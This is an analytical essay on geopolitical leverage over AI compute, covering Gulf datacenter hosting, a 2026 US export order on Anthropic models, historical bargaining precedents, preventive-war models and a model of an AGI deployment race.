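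Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of datacenters of all kinds in early 2026, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). The state-owned AI company Humain plans 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that systems with chips from the American company AMD are already serving customers in the country. In Humain's planned 84 MW expansion of its Nvidia deal, 50 MW are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

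All this is a small part of American computing power. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Companies had sold about 20 million of them worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. Suppose the total grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found. The US would then have, at the end of 2026, about

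*20 million × 2.6 × 0.72 ≈ 37 million*

The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 253,000, or 0.7% of the US total. Even if every Saudi datacenter were also full of new AI chips, the two countries together would have about 2% of the US total. By January 2028 Stargate UAE should hold two million, still about 2% as many as the 97 million or so the US would have.

The Gulf's share could rise later. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, counts 8 to 10 GW of planned capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. But Epoch AI, in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), doubts that the Gulf was ever going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI datacenters. Even 10% looks high, because Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the combined share of all countries outside the US, China and Europe at about 11% by the end of the decade.

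A single company may depend on the Gulf much more than the US does. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that total tripled in each of the next two years, Stargate UAE would provide about 13% of OpenAI's computing power in January 2028. The UAE therefore has more leverage over OpenAI than over Washington, and might get the company to lobby on its behalf.

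To see what a share is worth in a dispute, suppose a host takes a fraction *h* of the leader's computing power offline, while the rest keeps growing by a factor of *g* a year. The leader is back to its old total after

*T = −ln(1 − h) / ln g* years

| Share that goes offline | Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year | It grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 3 days | 10 days |
| 2% | 8 days | 4 weeks |
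| 10% | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| 30%, from several hosts acting together | 4½ months | 16 months |

Hosts have the most leverage when the leader's computing power grows slowly, for example because its own grid can't supply new datacenters. As with sabotage, the delay a host can cause matters less the further ahead the leader is.

### What Washington asked for

The UAE accepted strict terms to get its chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 10 July. It lets UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced AI chips in the country without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right, but theirs expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again. Anyone else in the UAE still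 needs a licence, and an American export control officer stationed there watches for smuggling.

The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American datacenters in return for American technology. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in the US. Saudi Arabia doesn't yet have the UAE's status, and Hancock quotes an analyst who thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

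These terms leave the UAE with less leverage than one might expect from the datacenters on its soil. Washington can stop shipments of new chips within months, and the UAE has given up the Chinese partners it might have turned to instead. The UAE also has investments in the US that Washington could freeze. The US and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and an AI leader could do the same to the assets of a host that seized its datacenters.

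### Cutting the power, seizing the chips or demanding access

A host in a dispute has three obvious moves. In the table, "relative power" means the site's share of the world's computing power compared with its share on the day of the dispute, assuming the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

| Host's move | Owner's counter-move | What the host has after a week | After a year | After three years |
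|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Move users to other sites, stop payments and chip deliveries | Idle but intact computers | Idle computers with 38% of their relative power | 6% of their relative power and no customer |
| Seize the hardware | Erase the weights or withhold the keys, block parts and updates | Chips that can run open-weight models | Mostly working chips, but no new ones | Old chips, with more of them failing |
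| Demand access to the model | Offer ordinary paid access, refuse to hand over the weights | Whatever access it already had | Access only if the owner still agrees | Access only if the owner still agrees |

Cutting the power works fastest, but it also hurts the host. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. If the UAE had built power stations for the campus, it would have to find other buyers for their electricity or leave the stations idle.

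A seizure gains little if the host already owns the hardware. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI only uses them. If OpenAI left, the first 200 MW would still give the UAE about two and a half times the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2023, which it could use to run open-weight models for its own hospitals, companies and army. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts several years, although the exact lifetime is disputed. Custody of a datacenter is therefore better as a fallback than as a threat, since the host keeps some AI even if the leader breaks its promises. A leader that expected a seizure could remove that fallback by exporting only chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signal from the leader's country.

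A host country that demands access to the models depends entirely on their owner's cooperation, because the models need updates and the host also wants next year's. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If they all came to rely on those models, losing access would hurt the UAE far more than losing the UAE as a customer would hurt OpenAI.

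### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without seizing or shutting down a datacenter. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours of receiving the order on 12 June, and they became available again on 1 July. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

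Hosting the servers wouldn't have protected a country from the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order covered transfers within a foreign country and to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to serve Emirati customers even from a datacenter in Abu Dhabi.

Hosting might even strengthen Washington's legal position. Frontier models typically run on servers in the US, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes, and users abroad reach them over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export. Copying a model's weights to a server in Abu Dhabi is much more clearly an export, and Rozenshtein thinks the government's powers fit weights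 best.

The episode is less informative about a dispute with a host country, because Anthropic obeyed and no foreign government tried to keep the models running. Washington also had reason to settle quickly, since a long ban on a frontier model could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. It might hesitate to cut off a host over a small dispute, because other hosts would then worry about relying on American AI.

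### Why a datacenter is not an oil field

Foreign-owned mines and oil fields are a more hopeful precedent for hosts. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mine or oil field opens, the foreign company can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has spent its money and found oil, it can't move the well, so the host can raise taxes or demand a share. Saudi Arabia took a quarter of Aramco, the American-owned company that pumped its oil, in 1973, raised its stake to 60% in 1974, and owned the whole company by 1980.

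A datacenter differs from an oil field in ways that mostly favour the foreign company. Oil keeps its value in the ground, but newer chips overtake old ones within three years, so the host has to bargain with the foreign company again for each generation of hardware. In the Gulf, much of the money at risk is also the host's own. Soliman says that the Gulf states provide the capital under many of the agreements, which greatly reduces the American companies' risk. Ownership may also move in the opposite direction from Aramco's, which passed from American companies to the Saudi state. According to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites, executives at G42, an Emirati AI company, have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

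Iran's experience in 1951 may be a closer match. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry, but its oil exports almost stopped after Britain withdrew its technicians and organised a boycott. Iran had the wells and the refinery, but it lacked tankers and customers. Similarly, a host that seized a datacenter would have the building but could not get the frontier model or more chips.

A datacenter's power stations, grid connections and cooling systems keep their value because they can serve several generations of chips, and a leader short of electricity at home may badly want them. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that permitting delays and crowded grids in the US make the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable". Epoch AI disagrees, citing research that energy costs more in the UAE than in the US, and thinks the US could eventually absorb datacenters diverted from elsewhere. It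 suspects companies build in the Gulf partly to attract Gulf investors. But Gulf investment in AI comes to tens of billions of dollars a year, while total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion, so withholding the money wouldn't stop the leader either.

Soliman also stresses location. Data takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. The difference matters for a live conversation but hardly for an AI agent that works on a task for an hour. The leader could therefore serve much of the demand from elsewhere.

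### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine once had physical custody of nuclear weapons that it couldn't readily use. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine might have found a way around the codes in time, but it would also have had to maintain the warheads without Russian help.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory. In return it got fuel for its nuclear power stations, American help with dismantling the weapons, and assurances from Russia, the US and Britain that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

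Ukraine couldn't fire the nuclear weapons on its territory, but it still got something for giving them up because other countries feared what it might do with them later. A host holding encrypted model weights has a weaker form of this leverage, since the leader might pay to get them back before somebody breaks the encryption. But the host would have to sell quickly, because a stolen model may be out of date within months, while a warhead can stay dangerous for decades.

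A host that gives up its hold on a datacenter would do better to take chips, power stations or money in return than a promise of access in ten years' time. Ukraine could use the reactor fuel it received whatever Russia did later, but the value of the assurances depended on Russia's behaviour long after Ukraine had given up the warheads.

### Would guaranteed access last?

Forethought proposes that American allies host secure datacenters for frontier AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. It argues that the companies would also gain leverage against the US government by having computers abroad. The June order casts doubt on this benefit. Anthropic is an American company with American managers and most of its staff within reach of American courts, so it would have had to obey the order wherever its servers were.

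Few of these allies host much AI computing power yet. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects countries that host datacenters to shape the future of AI, but finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI datacenters together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. South Korea, Italy and Australia have no major publicly known sites.

If allies did build many more datacenters, the guarantee would be strong while the leader lacked electricity at home and a rival was close behind. It would weaken as soon as the leader could do without the sites. A leader planning to break its promise could build the replacement first, as with lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that the first buildings in Abu Dhabi took about a year and a half, so at today's pace a leader might need at most two years to prepare. AI that sped up construction or found new sources of electricity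 would shorten that.

A host could make the guarantee last longer by bargaining over expansion instead of the finished building. If the host approves 1 GW of new power each year, and only while its own access continues, the leader would lose further expansion by cutting off that access. This works as long as the leader still wants to expand there.

Forethought's bolder idea, which it credits to the AI Futures Project, is that allies that supply the US with chips would later demand kill switches on American datacenters and use them if the US withdrew access to its AI. The switches would threaten far more computing power than the few percent that sits abroad. But the US would have to let foreigners install the means to destroy its most valuable industry, and a hacker or a false alarm might trigger the switches. Every new datacenter would also need them. If American computing power kept growing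 2.6-fold a year, switches only in the datacenters that existed when the deal was signed would cover 38% of it after one year and 6% after three.

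## What happens when a country sees its leverage shrinking?

Much of a laggard's leverage loses value every year, as the kill switches would. A laggard that expects this has a reason to use its leverage early. In the extreme case it may start a preventive war, choosing to fight now because it expects to be weaker later.

### Why a generous offer may not prevent a war

War is destructive, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is a commitment problem, because nobody can hold a state to a deal once it is strong enough to demand a better one. Two governments may therefore fight even if they agree on how strong each of them is and both want to avoid war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out how large and fast a shift in power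 has to be for this to happen.

Suppose AI produces a prize worth 1 every year. If the laggard fights now, each side secures 0.4 a year from then on, and the war destroys the remaining 0.2. Both would prefer an even split, which would give each 0.5 a year. But the laggard knows that the leader will have no reason to keep sharing the prize after the first year, because the laggard's threats will be worthless by then.

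The leader can still offer the laggard up to the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. If only two years matter, war is worth 0.8 to the laggard, so it takes the offer and accepts getting nothing in the second year. Over ten years war is worth 4, so the laggard fights, although the even split would have given it 5. With these numbers, the laggard does better by fighting if the prize lasts three years or more.

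Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so the laggard in this example could have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

### What would change the result

The example assumes that the laggard loses all its leverage at once, values every year equally and doesn't mind risk, and that the war settles the division permanently. If the laggard valued each year at less than 60% of the year before, it would accept the payment rather than fight, however long the prize lasted. It would also keep the peace if it could earn 0.35 a year without the leader's help, since one payment of 1 and nine years at 0.35 come to 4.15. The leader could match the value of war by handing over existing assets worth another 3 at the start.

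The speed of the decline matters most. If what the laggard could win by fighting falls by only 0.04 a year, from 0.4 in the first year to 0.04 in the tenth, the leader can keep the peace by giving the laggard 0.76 in the first year, 0.68 in the second, and steadily less until it gives 0.04 in the tenth. These transfers total 4, which equals the value to the laggard of fighting at once, and in every later year the remaining transfers are still worth as much to it as a war. The leader keeps 6, which is more than it would get by fighting.

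Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the sudden case, the leader could get 4 by force this year and 9 next year, a shift of 5, while the two sides save only 2 by not fighting.

The figure of 0.4 suits a blockade or a short conventional war better than a nuclear exchange. If nuclear war left the laggard with only 0.05 a year, ten years of it would be worth 0.5, and the leader could easily offer more. Powell's version of preventive war leads to a similar conclusion. War destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. A patient rival then attacks if

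*Δ × (1 − d) > d*

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys more than half, no increase is large enough, because Δ can't exceed 1. But the formula assumes that a later war would be just as destructive, and the threat of that destruction gives even a weak state some bargaining power. An AI leader that could disarm the laggard might be able to win a later war with almost no destruction.

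The leader can sometimes avoid the problem by sharing the sources of its strength instead of the income from them. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. An AI leader could give the laggard chips, power stations or models that the laggard can run by itself.

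The laggard also has to be careful about what it gives in return. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A laggard that traded its submarines or lithography know-how for a yearly payment would risk the leading power using that concession to press for more.

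*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests an AI that refuses to overpower other countries, which Forethought also proposes, and a reliable lie detector for the leading country's rulers. The lie detector would help less, because it could reveal only what the current rulers intend. In Fearon's model, a rising state may be sincere today and still break a deal once it is stronger.

### Would a laggard really attack?

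Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest." In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise would outlast its weakness. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war, but probably didn't cause the war by itself.

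A laggard in AI might behave similarly. It is unlikely to launch missiles because of a forecast about superintelligence, but it might take greater risks in a crisis that began over something else. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war, because China and the United States already quarrel over the island and it makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

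They also give several reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless computing. But the US risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a laggard might take a similar risk if it could see the leader's AI rapidly improving itself. It could also start with sabotage, as MAIM's supporters expect.

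Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that governments know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows how bad life would be if another state won the AI race. A laggard's rulers who started a nuclear war would be choosing a certain catastrophe to avoid an uncertain one. This is a strong reason for nuclear restraint but a weaker reason to avoid lesser attacks, and it would lose force if the leading power began to mistreat other countries that had fallen behind.

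### Can the laggard adapt in time?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the danger depends mainly on how fast, in calendar time, AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If a laggard adapts too slowly, it is dangerously exposed for a period. That could happen because AI takes off within weeks, or because the laggard's bureaucracy takes years to react to much slower progress.

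The next table applies this test, with times made up for illustration.

| What the leader does, and the laggard's answer | Leader is ready after | Laggard notices after | Laggard then needs | Laggard is exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches radar satellites; netting over roads | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months | No time, with 18 months to spare |
| Fills the sea with sensors; new submarines | 3 years | 1 year | 6 years | 4 years |
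| Uses better software on data it already collects; netting over roads | 1 month | 2 years | 6 months | About 2 years and 5 months |
| Uses the same software, but tests it for two years first; netting over roads | 2 years | 2 years | 6 months | 6 months |

A visible build-up by the leading power gives the laggard time to respond, but it also creates a motive for preventive war by showing the laggard that its position is getting worse. If the leading power's intelligence analysis improves sharply in secret, the laggard is more exposed but lacks this motive, because it doesn't know it is weakening. It may instead refuse a compromise it should accept.

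Before its 1904 war with Japan, Russia offered Japan almost no concessions over Korea and Manchuria because Russian leaders wrongly thought Japan would never dare to attack. Japan's much better intelligence service had found out where Russian forces were weak. But as Fearon explains, Japan couldn't prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. An AI leader that had learned to track a laggard's nuclear launchers would have the same reason to keep that secret.

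The laggard could also make the opposite mistake and attack over a breakthrough that hadn't happened. It can estimate the size of the leader's datacenters from satellite pictures, but not what is running in them. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of such ambiguity, and that faster progress might therefore be more stable. The bargaining model implies the opposite, because gradual change lets the leader placate the laggard with concessions. Faster progress would shorten the period of ambiguity, but it could also make the final shift in power too large for any concessions to offset.

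If Fearon is right that AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability, a nuclear-armed laggard has much less reason to fight, because the most important threat it can make isn't getting weaker.

### Do arsenals only buy time?

On one view, a nuclear arsenal only delays its owner's defeat. Long-range missiles and multiple warheads threatened the nuclear balance during the Cold War, but they arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond with submarines and stronger silos. If the US had had modern missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers, it would have been much more tempted to strike. AI could deliver several decades of weapons research within a few years, and a laggard without comparable AI could do little with the extra time its arsenal gave it.

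Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that institutions and politics would slow even a fast takeoff. If the technology changed overnight, the leader would still have to test it, rewrite its military doctrine and prepare thousands of steps without alarming its target. Its rulers might also worry about public approval. Technological superiority doesn't always bring political control, as the US found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

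Perry World House also expects armed forces to absorb AI over years rather than months. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is more worried because AI, combined with drones, phone hacking and space sensors, is making mobile targets trackable. But Bracken observes that no technological advantage lasts very long, since others copy it or develop something better.

A leader's slow institutions protect a laggard only if the laggard's own institutions are faster. The Soviet navy, for example, was slow to respond while the US was tracking its submarines. An AI leader could also have its AI do much of the testing and planning, leaving people to make only the final decision. Political caution about that decision would probably outlast any engineering delay, but a laggard can't count on every future president being cautious.

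Countries also differ in what they can do with the extra time. China's public models trail American ones by only months, so China could use its own AI to design decoys and repair its networks. North Korea or Pakistan could put up netting within months, but would probably need outside help to counter more advanced threats.

### Arsenals and arms control in 2025 and 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House, Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up were key obstacles to extending it. In March, France announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" for Europe. In July, China tested a missile over the Pacific, only two years after its previous test there, which had been its first since the 1980s.

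The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the US, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. Pimpale predicts that fear of a rival's AI will lead states to build more weapons, decide faster and contest each other's satellites well before anyone can carry out a disarming strike.

| Laggard's response | Main weakness | Signs by December 2026 |
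|---|---|---|
| More weapons | AI may let the leader counter each new silo for less than the silo costs | China and France are enlarging their arsenals |
| Launch on warning | A false alarm could start a war | China is probably moving towards it |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Using them in peacetime would be very provocative | China and Russia had already tested them, in 2007 and 2021 |
| Arms-control offers | The leader may have little reason to agree | In September 2025 Russia offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the US did too |
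| Catching up in AI | The leader keeps moving, and can withhold chips | China's public models are months behind, and it has a prototype EUV machine |

These steps are weak evidence that any government is already preparing for a large American lead in AI. A laggard doing so would probably take most of them, but each has another explanation. China's new silo fields became public in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. France says it wants to protect other Europeans. Golden Dome gives Russia and China a reason to add missiles whether or not AI improves it. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

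The leader is arming too. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the US would focus on limited nuclear options that could manage escalation in its favour in a great-power war. A laggard can't easily tell whether such plans are meant to deter it or defeat it.

Building more weapons helps a laggard most in the short term. Suppose a new silo and its missile cost the laggard $100 million, and destroying them costs the leader $50 million. Each new silo forces the leader to spend money and time, and the leader can't attack until it is able to destroy the new silos too. But the laggard will run out of money first unless it is twice as rich, and a leader made wealthy by AI could afford to keep up even if destroying a silo cost more than building one.

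Pimpale is pessimistic about arms control because traditional treaties worked only when both sides faced similar burdens, and a leader has no incentive to limit satellites or interceptors if only the laggard would gain. This objection is strong once the lead is large. Before then, the leader may still fear the laggard's arsenal or be unsure that it will stay ahead, so a laggard should make its offers while the leader still has reason to accept them.

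Slow military adoption also helps, according to Perry World House, because agreements reached now would cover capabilities that will keep changing for years. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to commit to human control over any use of nuclear weapons, build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems and move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Moving away from prompt retaliation would reduce the risk of an accident, but a laggard with silo-based missiles would give up part of its protection against a first strike.

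### Rushing to deploy first

Some laggards may be close enough to try to win the race themselves, even with an AI that they don't trust. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, models two equal countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental task a person can. Let AGI be worth *V*, and let π be the chance that it does what its makers want. If it doesn't, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Deploying costs *I*, and the country that comes second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

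*First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*Second: SπV − (1 − π)D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines because a country that waits suffers it too. It cancels out when the country compares coming first with coming second, so even a worse catastrophe wouldn't make waiting more attractive. A country prefers to deploy first once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), but it expects to gain from deploying only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region" because each country deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so.

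Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, a catastrophe causes a loss of 10, and AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. If the second country gets nothing, the race starts once AGI is worth 2, even though deploying it isn't worthwhile until it is worth 12. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead, deploying wouldn't be worthwhile until AGI was worth 102, but the race would still start at 2.

| Second country's share | Countries race once AGI is worth | Deploying is worthwhile once AGI is worth | Payoff from coming first, if AGI is worth 8 | Payoff from coming second |
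|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 | −2 | −5 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | −3 | −4 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | −3.6 | −3.4 |
| 50% | Never | 24 | −4 | −3 |

Tan assumes that AGI will let the winner dominate every field and escape nuclear retaliation, and so sets the second country's share of the prize at about zero. The table shows that a large gap between first and second place is enough to drive the race, even without complete domination. Both countries still race when the loser gets a quarter of the prize. As the loser's share grows, the suicide region moves to higher values, and it disappears only when that share reaches about 45%.

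A promised share narrows that gap only if the countries believe the promise. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner will keep it, a promised 45% has the same effect as a guaranteed 22.5%, and both countries still race when AGI is worth 8. Leverage that survives the race, such as a secure arsenal or control of a scarce input, could make the race less reckless by giving the loser a way to enforce the promise.

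The model is also built on the assumption that at least one country will deploy. When AGI is worth 8 and the loser gets none of it, coming first is worth −2 and coming second −5, but if neither country deployed, both would get zero. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both countries choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The suicide region therefore applies to countries that have already given up on mutual restraint.

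The model also applies to the US and China only while they are close, because a country three years behind can't choose to deploy first. Even then, inspections would calm both countries only while neither was close to AGI. If inspections revealed that one was about to finish, the other might release an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a guaranteed share for the loser.
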